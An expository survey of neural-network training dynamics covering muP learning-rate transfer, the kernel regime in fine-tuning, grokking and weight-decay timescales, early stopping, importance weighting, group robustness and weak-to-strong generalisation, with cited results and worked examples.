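Each unit in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of C inputs, where C is the width of the layer below. The random starting weights are unrelated to the inputs, so the terms have random signs and their sum grows only as √C. An update is computed from the inputs, so its terms tend to have the same sign and their sum grows as C. Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/C. Going from a width of 128 to 2,048 divides it by 16. The embedding layer keeps its learning rate because it looks up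 a vector for each token instead of computing a sum over C inputs.

If training at a given base learning rate changes features equally in networks of every width, the best base rate may also be the same at every width. Developers could then tune it on a small model and use it on a large one. Many open models have used variants of muP for this purpose. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) also points to signs of muP, or something similar, in several commercial models.

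Finite networks do show the predicted stability. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) trained Transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048, the largest with about a billion weights, for 10,000 steps each. Under muP, the best learning rate settled at a finite value as width grew, and a simple formula predicted the final loss well. An error in the learning rate also raised the loss relatively less in wider models. Under the standard parametrisation, the best rate settled too, but training was unstable and the formula's prediction error was about three times as large.

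This evidence is about learning rates, and it is weaker than evidence that a finite network computes nearly the same function as the infinite one. It also covers only width. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a small 12-layer model transferred to wider models but not to a much deeper one, which trained poorly. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need a smaller peak learning rate even under muP, and its recipe uses a separate rule for run length.

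### Does muP work for the reason its derivation gives?

The derivation takes width to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed. In real runs, the steps far outnumber the width, with perhaps a million steps and a width of a few thousand. Developers often scale the data in proportion to the number of weights, in which case doubling the width quadruples the steps. Kalra and Barkeshli call it surprising that the learning rate transfers at all under these conditions.

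Kosson and colleagues tested the central assumption that a layer's updates align with its inputs better than its weights do, by a factor that grows as √C, where C is the layer's width. In language models with the LLaMA architecture, this held only briefly at the start of training. The factor then fell to about 1, regardless of width.

Batch size explains part of the change. When an update averages over many tokens, its effect on each token combines that token's own contribution with interference from all the others. For unrelated tokens, the ratio of interference to the token's own contribution is about √(B/C), where B is the number of tokens per batch. With a fixed batch size, this ratio goes to zero as width goes to infinity. In these experiments B was 1,048,576 and C was at most 6,144, so the ratio was at least 13. At the start of training, the tokens' gradients are similar enough to reinforce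 one another, so the assumption holds for a while.

Once the factor has fallen to 1, muP's rule makes a wide model's updates too small. For a model 16 times as wide, muP prescribes relative updates (the size of an update as a fraction of the size of the weights) that are 4 times smaller. The wide model no longer has an advantage in alignment to make up for this, so it changes its features 4 times too slowly.

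Weight decay can correct this. Under AdamW, the weights eventually reach a size at which decay balances growth. After that, the relative update is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The common version of muP divides η by 16 and leaves λ alone, so the relative update stays 4 times smaller. The "independent" version also multiplies λ by 16, which keeps ηλ unchanged and makes the relative update the same at both widths. This contradicts muP's own rule. Kosson and colleagues, like several earlier studies, found that the learning rate transferred well with the independent version and poorly with the common one.

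On this account, muP's scaling works as a learning-rate warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training. The relative updates begin 16 times smaller than they would be without muP and catch up over a few weight-decay timescales. By a simplified formula from the same work, updates with Instella-MoE's weight decay of 0.00004 per update would reach 90% of their full size after about 87,000 steps, a fifth of that run, though Kosson and colleagues say the formula overestimates the time. They recovered most of the benefit when they replaced muP with an explicit exponential warm-up. A long linear warm-up did not work as well.

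Kalra and Barkeshli instead attribute nearly all of the benefit to the embedding layer's learning rate. For a Transformer trained with AdamW, muP differs from the standard parametrisation in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations. Their version of the standard parametrisation shrinks every layer's learning rate as width grows, including the embedding layer's. Keeping the embedding layer's rate constant made the standard version match muP, and shrinking it in muP brought the instability back. They also found that the stable versions transferred without weight decay, and that weight decay alone did not fix the unstable ones.

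The two explanations disagree less than they seem to. Kosson and colleagues also saw partial transfer without weight decay, which they explain by the weights growing until the relative updates no longer depend on the learning rate. The baselines also differed. In their runs without muP, Kosson and colleagues did not shrink any layer's learning rate with width, so the embedding layer never had the shrinking rate that Kalra and Barkeshli blame for the instability. Neither study comes close to the reference budget. Kalra and Barkeshli stopped at 10,000 steps, and the main comparison by Kosson and colleagues, with 20 billion tokens, works out at about 19,000 steps. If weight decay takes over late in training, its role should be larger in runs fifty times as long, because the missing correction would have more time to harm training.

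muP is a useful rule for developers, suggested by a limit theorem and supported by experiments. The theorem alone gives little reason to trust the rule at an untested depth, batch size or training length.

### Fine-tuning comes closer to the kernel regime

A pre-trained model already has useful features, so fine-tuning it on a new task may need only a small change. The linearisation around the pre-trained weights could then be accurate at ordinary widths. This matters for data attribution, unlearning and certification methods that rely on the NTK, since developers would mostly apply them to pre-trained models.

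In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, with the fixed kernel at its pre-trained weights. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and phrased each task as filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The kernel came close to fine-tuning's performance on 12 tasks, and on 8 of these, fine-tuning also behaved like its linearisation.

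| Task (16 examples per class) | Fine-tuning accuracy | Fixed-kernel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| News topic (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% |

How closely the kernel matches fine-tuning seems to depend largely on the prompt. The TREC prompt was only a colon, which gives little information about the task. Without prompts, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points. This fits a theorem in the same work, which shows that fine-tuning approaches kernel behaviour as width grows if wider pre-trained models get ever closer to solving the task before fine-tuning.

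The criteria for kernel behaviour were generous. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change, on average, by up to twice their size. The learning rate also matters. On AG News, the fixed kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam left the kernel regime, probably because the best results came from a larger learning rate.

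A developer can also push training towards the kernel regime. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pre-trained weights. Without the penalty, their bound on how far the weights move is proportional to training time t. The penalty replaces t with (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. The bound on the gap between the model and its linearisation still grows with t, so the penalty guarantees linear behaviour only for a limited time. Too strong a penalty also prevents the model from learning the task.

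Measurements on newer models support a weaker version of the kernel description. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning, while its direction stayed very stable. If only the size changes, the starting kernel still predicts the path of training, but not the speed.

Of all the stages of training, reinforcement learning may stay closest to the kernel regime. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compared the kernel of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The kernel, measured on 256 samples, barely changed. This is plausible because the small learning rates used at this stage limit how far the weights move. But a run with a higher learning rate or many more steps could leave the kernel regime,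 so developers who rely on the linearisation would have to repeat the measurement on their own model.

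## What does grokking show about when to stop training?

A network can fit its training data while close to the kernel regime and leave that regime much later. In some experiments, its accuracy on new examples then jumps from chance to nearly perfect, long after its training accuracy reached 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". A limit theorem may be correct about the model at the end of such a run but wrong about the model that stopping earlier would have produced.

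### One run, two verdicts

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with about 400,000 weights outside its embedding layers, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known task is division modulo 97, where x/y is the whole number from 0 to 96 that gives x when multiplied by y, after removing multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 97 + 1. The full table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as an unrelated symbol, with no information about the numbers' size or order.

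The network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Somebody who tested it at step 10,000 would have concluded that it had memorised its examples and learned nothing about division. The same test at the reference budget of one million steps would have shown that it could divide. The loss on the held-out half was even more misleading, because it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell.

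The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries available for training, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore multiply the time by five to eight. On a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within its training budget, even with 95% of the table. The experiment doesn't show whether it needed more steps or would never have learned the rule.

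### An early solution and a late one

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that one training run can have two implicit biases in succession. The theorems cover gradient flow on homogeneous networks with a large initialisation scale α, a starting output of zero and a small weight decay λ. Such a network first reaches the solution that a fixed kernel would give, and later moves to one with a large margin (in classification) or small weights (in regression).

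The switch comes from the shrinking of the starting weights. After a flow time t, weight decay has reduced their scale from α to about αe^(−λt). In a network with L layers, a small change in the direction of the weights alters the output in proportion to (αe^(−λt))^L. While that factor is large, a tiny turn is enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change, even if the weights have already lost most of their length. The kernel phase ends when αe^(−λt) gets close to 1, at about

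$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$$

With learning rate η, this is log α/(ηλ) steps, or 2.3 weight-decay timescales for α = 10 and 4.6 for α = 100.

Lyu and colleagues call the switch sharp because its duration becomes negligible compared with the wait as α goes to infinity. This ratio also shrinks only logarithmically in α. In a two-layer network, the factor takes about 2.3/λ to fall from 10 to 0.1, whatever α is. By this rough measure, the switch takes as long as the wait at α = 10, and falls to a tenth of the wait only at α = 10¹⁰. The theorem also guarantees only a KKT point, which may not have the largest margin.

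Their experiments show how long the wait can be. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which gives a timescale of five million steps. After one million steps, the network had fitted all its training data, but its test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy reached 100% after roughly ten million steps. In a second experiment, a model had to complete a multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula predicts 230,000 steps for that run, which is roughly the right order of magnitude but only about a quarter of the observed number.

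More training can also make a model worse. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal linear network on 32 points from two well-separated groups. The early solution, which has the largest Euclidean margin, suits such data, and it classified every test point correctly. The late solution favours sparse weights, which do not suit the data, and test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. Training accuracy was perfect before and after this drop, which they called misgrokking.

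### Where the weight-decay timescale comes from

The toy model with inputs (1, 2) and target 5 is enough to derive the timescale. A run that starts with weights (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), which differs from the solution closest to the origin, (1, 2), by (2, −1). This leftover doesn't affect the training prediction, so gradient descent never removes it.

Weight decay does remove it. Each step multiplies the leftover part c by 1 − ηλ, and nothing in the training loss pushes back:

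$$c_k = (1-\eta\lambda)^k c_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda k} c_0$$

Shrinking it from c₀ to a tolerance ε therefore takes about (1/ηλ) log(c₀/ε) steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, the timescale is 1,000 steps. The model fits its training example in about ten steps. Its prediction for the new input (1, 0) starts at 3 after fitting and drifts towards 1, and it takes about 3,000 steps to get within 0.1. (Weight decay also shrinks the fitted part, but only by about 0.2%.)

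*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) works out the general version for linear models. Only some of the directions that the training data leave free affect predictions on new inputs, and only those can delay generalisation. The timescale also depends on how the optimiser applies the decay. If the penalty is part of the loss and the optimiser uses momentum β, the timescale is (1 − β)/(ηλ), which at β = 0.9 is ten times shorter than without momentum. If the decay acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW, the timescale is 1/(ηλ). Kim's theory leaves out adaptive optimisers, and it does not explain the abrupt jump in accuracy or any grokking without weight decay.

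### Delays measured in 2026

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured the delay directly. They trained a one-layer transformer on half the table for addition modulo 97, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten random seeds for each weight decay:

| Weight decay λ | Timescale 1/(ηλ), in steps | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | The same, in timescales |
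|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 3,333 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 500 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 87 |
| 5.0 | 200 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

Truong and colleagues conclude that weight decay of 0.01 or less is too weak to cause grokking. But those runs ended after 15,000 steps, which is only 0.15 of a timescale at a decay of 0.01. If all the weights had simply shrunk at the rate ηλ, their squared length would have fallen by 26%. It fell by 19%, so the shrinking had barely begun. If grokking takes at least 1.3 timescales, it would have needed at least 130,000 steps. The network didn't generalise within 15,000 steps, but the zero in that row can't show that it never would have. At a decay of 5, by contrast,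 the penalty probably stopped the network from learning at all.

Their proposed law makes the delay between memorising and generalising proportional to 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of the ratio of the weights' squared length at memorisation to its value after grokking. Across seven table sizes, the predicted and measured delays were correlated at r = 0.91, but forecasts made at the moment of memorisation were off by 35% on average. They also report that AdamW shrinks the squared length about 41% faster than weight decay alone would, at a rate of 0.0014 per step instead of 0.001. The comparison is wrong because when every weight shrinks at a rate of 0.001 per step, the squared length shrinks at 0.002. The measured rate is therefore slower than weight decay alone would produce, which suggests that the gradients were still partly counteracting the decay.

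The timescale predicts grokking less reliably when the learning rate changes. With weight decay fixed at 1, grokking took 840 steps at a learning rate of 0.002, or 1.7 timescales. At 0.0001 it took about 100,000 steps, or ten timescales, and one of the five runs had still not generalised when it ended. The product ηλ gives the right order of magnitude in this experiment, but it is too imprecise for a developer to use as a stopping rule. *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay that also depends on the batch size.

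### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay in their million-step run, so grokking doesn't require weight decay. But they found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried.

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives a solvable example of another cause of delayed generalisation. Each input contains one useful feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and many random features unrelated to the label. The model quickly fits its training examples using the random features, but its coefficient on the useful feature, a product of two trained weights, grows over a time proportional to 1/ε. The weak signal alone is enough to delay generalisation, so switching off weight decay doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour has settled.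 Weight decay can also prevent generalisation altogether. With 400 examples, 360 random features and ε = 0.01, a decay of 0.001 drives the useful coefficient to zero.

Yet many experiments without weight decay never grok. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these failures to rounding. A classifier turns its outputs, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads every other by about 16, the sum rounds to its largest term. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct logit receives no gradient.

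Networks reach this point because, once they have fitted the data, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradient points largely in that direction, which also explains part of the delay before networks generalise. They trained networks without weight decay on addition modulo 113. With enough data, the networks began to generalise, then stopped improving when the rounding errors appeared. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which allow a lead of about 36, let them improve for longer. With less data, the errors came before any progress on new examples, so the networks seemed only to memorise.

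Two repairs support this explanation. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly, the networks grokked without weight decay. When they removed the part of the gradient that only scales the logits, the networks generalised with almost no delay. However, the linear replacement also gives the loss a polynomial tail, and the maximum-margin theorem for linear classifiers fails for such losses. The first repair therefore allows training to continue but changes the solution it approaches.

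Rounding also stops linear classifiers from fully converging. If the constants in the convergence rates are set to one, the loss falls as 1/t, so a 32-bit softmax would round it to zero after roughly ten million steps. The weights would still be 0.06 radians from the maximum-margin direction, and further training would barely move them, so even an arbitrarily long run wouldn't reach the infinite-time limit.

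### Is the length of the weights the cause?

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains grokking by the weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights. On this account, the training loss is low at any large enough norm, but the test loss is low only within a middle range. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data early but generalise only later, once its norm has fallen into that range. The repaired networks of Prieto and colleagues are a counterexample, since their norms rose substantially while they grokked.

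In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a companion paper to the delay law, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the weight norm at which small networks grokked on modular addition. For a given task and weight decay, this norm varied by only 1–2% as the amount of training data changed. To get better evidence than this correlation, they then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks grokked at every norm in the main range, so no particular norm was necessary, but a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the time to grok. If a run is too short, a larger norm could therefore appear to prevent grokking when it only delays it.

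Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon restored the norm. The result also changed in networks with LayerNorm, a component that rescales a layer's activations and so makes the overall size of many weights irrelevant. Many language models use this kind of normalisation. These results suggest that the norm controls the speed of grokking in networks where it controls the scale of the output, but we can't assume that it does so in a language model.

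### Do the features have to change?

A model can grok even when its features stay fixed, although Lyu and colleagues explain grokking by a move from fixed to changing features. The toy model above is linear, so its features are fixed, and its prediction on a new input still improved long after it had fitted its training data. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without trained layers.

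In neural networks trained on modular arithmetic, the features do keep changing. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain how weight decay can drive this change. The decay stops the network from fitting its targets exactly. With a fixed kernel and two layers, the fraction of a target component that remains unlearned is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

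where Λ is the kernel's strength in that direction. For λ = 0.001, the fraction is 0.2% if Λ = 1 and 17% if Λ = 0.01. The largest errors are in the directions that the current features represent worst, and in the authors' theory these errors strengthen the missing features.

Pracher and colleagues trained a grid of 7,560 small networks with different learning rates (η) and weight decays (λ). The kernel continued to develop the structure needed for modular addition after training accuracy had levelled off, and the time to generalise scaled as 1/(ηλ). They point out that the scaling alone is little evidence of feature learning, because linear models follow it too. Researchers have to measure the features to find out whether a late improvement comes from new ones.

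### Does the timescale mean anything for language models?

For Instella-MoE, the timescale at the peak learning rate was 25,000 updates, and pre-training lasted about 17 timescales. The arithmetic networks that grokked reliably took between 1.3 and about 10 timescales. If language models behaved the same way, pre-training would be long enough for the late phase to finish.

But the derivation assumes a fixed training set that the network has already fitted. In a run that uses most of its text only once, every batch brings new gradients, and a weight direction that didn't affect the loss on earlier text may affect it on the next batch. The weight-decay timescale then measures how quickly old updates fade. In Instella-MoE, the direct contribution of an update shrank to 37% of its original size after 25,000 more updates, or about 420 billion tokens, unless later text reinforced it. The run lasted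 17 such periods, but that doesn't show that it had passed a grokking transition.

The amount of training data is another reason to doubt the comparison. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small transformers grok roughly when they can memorise a dataset faster than they can learn its rule. Smaller models, which memorise more slowly, generalised without delay. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers could store about 0.8 bits per weight. At that rate, Instella-MoE's 16 billion weights could hold about 13 billion bits. Its final loss of 1.7 corresponds to about 2.5 bits of remaining uncertainty per token, or 17 trillion bits over the whole run, more than a thousand times that capacity. The capacity estimate is rough because it comes from tiny models trained on random labels, but a model this size clearly could not memorise its whole training set before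 generalising. It could still memorise particular passages, especially repeated ones.

Researchers who look for grokking in pre-training therefore have to redefine it. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) notes that the training loss may level off before a model has seen the later data, and that a model may generalise at very different times on different tasks. A single date for when the whole model generalises then makes little sense.

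Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, studied individual grammatical rules. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that each contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and its relevant context, and they used exposure to these phrases in place of the usual split between training and test examples. They found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena, and the model's internal representations also became better predictors of whether a sentence was acceptable. This is evidence that individual skills can generalise late in pre-training, but it doesn't show that weight decay sets the delay or that safety-relevant behaviour follows the same pattern.

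### Testing a model at one checkpoint

A safety test of a saved model, or checkpoint, remains valid for that checkpoint because its weights no longer change, but the result may not hold for a model that has trained further. Performance on new inputs changed completely after training accuracy had reached 100% in both the division network, which improved, and the misgrokking classifier, which got worse. Misgrokking is more worrying for a developer, but the evidence for it comes from a linear classifier with 32 training examples. Nobody has shown that a language model can lose a safe behaviour this way.

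The training stages that shape a model's behaviour are usually far too short for the weight-decay mechanism to take effect. Instella-MoE's reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,400 updates and used no weight decay. Even with a decay of 0.1, its learning rate of 0.000001 would have made the mechanism's timescale ten million updates. Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 with the same decay would have a timescale of one million updates. A theorem about the late, low-norm solution therefore doesn't describe the models these stages produce. Their behaviour depends on the early phase, and other slow processes, such as learning from a weak signal, could still change it if training continued.

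The practical remedy is to repeat the tests as training continues. When weight decay is active and the model makes many passes over its data, a change of this kind takes at least one or two timescales of extra training to appear, and may take ten. Even a series of identical results does not prove stability, since the division network showed almost no progress on new examples for 100,000 steps. Measurements inside a network can reveal changes earlier, as they did for the kernels that Pracher and colleagues tracked. But those researchers knew which structure a network needs for modular addition, and nobody has a comparable description of a model that is about to become less honest.

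## When is an early-stopped model better than the one training converges to?

The division network needed its very long run to generalise. On other problems, extra training makes a model worse, and for some of these the converged model is provably bad. Early stopping means ending training while the training loss is still falling. It tends to help when the training data contain errors or accidental patterns that a model fits only late in training.

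### Noisy labels and overconfident classifiers

Suppose that 80% of patients with certain symptoms recover. The best prediction for each of them is an 80% chance of recovery, and a model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. A classifier with more weights than training examples can usually separate its training data perfectly, even when the outcomes are partly random. Its weights then grow without bound as their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution.

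In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compared stopping such a run early with continuing it indefinitely. They assumed Gaussian inputs and a label that is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w*·x)), where w* is the vector of true weights. They measured calibration error as the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. If training stops at the right time, the calibration error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, and the loss on new data approaches the lowest possible value. If training never stops, the loss on new data goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

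The growing weights cause both failures. For the patients above, the correct score w·x is log 4, or about 1.39. Weights that point in the right direction but are ten times too long give a score of 13.9 and a predicted probability of 99.9999%. The expected loss is then 2.77 instead of 0.50, because each of the 20% who don't recover adds a loss of 13.9. As the weights keep growing, every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

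The weights grow only as log t, so the loss is still far from infinite at any real budget. A new example that lies as far on the wrong side of the boundary as the support vectors lie on the right side has a loss of about log t, or 13.8 at the reference budget. That is already a bad loss, so in this case the limit is a reasonable guide to the harm in finite runs.

Dividing all the weights by a constant after training would reduce the overconfidence, but it wouldn't change which examples the classifier gets wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore also studied the error rate, which depends only on the direction of the weights. They considered problems with n examples and about n log n input features, only a few of which matter. On these problems, the error rate of every classifier that fits all its training data exceeds the minimum by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). With early stopping, the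 excess shrinks as a power of n under weak conditions. If the constants in these bounds are one and there are no other logarithmic factors, getting within 10 percentage points of the minimum takes at most about 40,000 examples with early stopping and at least e¹⁰⁰ without it.

In the proof, training stops when the training loss falls to the level that the true weights, or their most important components, would give on the same data, but nobody knows that level in a real problem. Wu and colleagues say that this stopping rule is not a practical algorithm, and that the theorem describes gradient descent with an optimally tuned stopping time.

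A penalty on the length of the weights has a similar effect to early stopping. For any smooth convex loss, the weights after t steps at learning rate η provably lie within 45° of the solution with an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt), and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. With that λ, the weight-decay timescale 1/(ηλ) is exactly t steps, so stopping after 10,000 steps is roughly like training to convergence with a weight-decay timescale of 10,000 steps. A developer who switches from early stopping to a penalty still has to choose λ, which is as hard as choosing t.

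### Reweighting fades as training continues

Developers often multiply the loss on some examples by a constant to give more weight to rare groups or serious errors. On separable data, limit theory predicts that this importance weighting has no lasting effect, because the maximum-margin solution depends only on where the examples lie.

Under the exponential loss, multiplying an example's loss by c has the same effect as subtracting log c from its score:

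$$c\,e^{-w\cdot z} = e^{-(w\cdot z-\log c)}$$

A weight of 256 is equivalent to a fixed 5.5 points of score. Once all the scores are much larger than 5.5, the weight makes little difference.

We can calculate how long this takes for a classifier wx + b trained on two examples, a positive one at x = +1 with a weight of 256 and a negative one at x = −1. Both w and b start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.001. The boundary should end up at 0, but it is at −0.70 after 1,000 steps, −0.27 after a million and still −0.11 after a trillion. A negative test example at −0.5, however, is classified correctly from about step 7,300. Predictions on test data can therefore stop changing long before the boundary stops moving.

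Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the prediction on neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, or 625,000 steps, there was no clear relation left. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which raises agreement, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

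An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, as expected if the growing weights had removed it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalise large weights, did not. Removing examples from one class did change the predictions, because it changes where the training examples lie.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same fading when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme importance weights, the predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The weights still affect the predictions then, so a developer who trusted the limit theorem would give up on a method that works.

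*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) later narrowed the claim. It reports that the weights affect how fast a linear model converges on separable data, and that they also affect the solution on data the model can't separate. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and again found that the weights had an effect early in training that later disappeared. Language models never fit all their pre-training data, so the limit result gives no reason to think that the effect of weighting different kinds of text disappears during pre-training.

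### Accuracy on rare groups

A model can be accurate on average and still fail on a small group. In the Waterbirds dataset, most photographs of waterbirds have a water background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by using the background to classify the bird.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried to prevent this with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It works like reweighting with weights that adapt during training. They used two other datasets as well: CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare, and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracies on the worst group of test examples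 were:

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | no gain |

The converged networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, including the rare ones. That leaves Group DRO almost no loss to reweight, and it brought no improvement on CelebA. Earlier in training, the network cannot yet fit every example, so the objective determines which groups it fits.

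Early stopping alone made performance on the worst group much worse on two of the three datasets, because an ordinary network learns the common pattern first. It helped only when combined with an objective that protects the rare group. The L2 penalty had to be strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, which on Waterbirds meant 10,000 times the usual value.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO to training with fixed weights that make every group count equally. They chose each method's stopping point and penalty using held-out data. Training with fixed weights reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training.

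### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may have to supervise models that are more capable than they are, and some of their labels will then be wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem by fine-tuning strong "student" models from the GPT-4 family on labels from weaker "supervisor" models. Each student was scored by the share of the performance gap it recovered. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

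Nearly all the students did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, the largest ones often recovered more than half the gap. In reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would copy the supervisor's errors and so would not improve on the supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which a classifier with zero error on the weak labels reproduces them, errors included. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen in reward modelling. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first pass over the data. Since the student had not seen any example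 twice, it was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorising particular labels.

Stopping training at the best point, as judged by correct labels, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because the method is supposed to work without correct labels. When they used the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop, the gain on language tasks was only about 5 points.

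### Why a student can learn the truth before the errors

A simple model explains the rise and fall. If only the last layer of a very wide student is trained, its output after time t is

$$f_t(x) = \sum_i (1-e^{-\psi_i t})\,a_i\,e_i(x)$$

where the functions e_i are the patterns the student can represent, a_i is the amount of pattern i in the teacher's labels, and ψ_i is the speed at which the student learns it. Suppose the labels contain a correct pattern with ψ = 1 and an error with ψ = 0.001. At t = 10, the student has learned 99.995% of the correct pattern and 1% of the error. At t = 10,000, it has learned practically all of both.

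*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of model to prove that early stopping lets a student surpass its teacher. It also proves limits on the gain. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, so a strong student can't become accurate by learning from a teacher that is barely better than chance.

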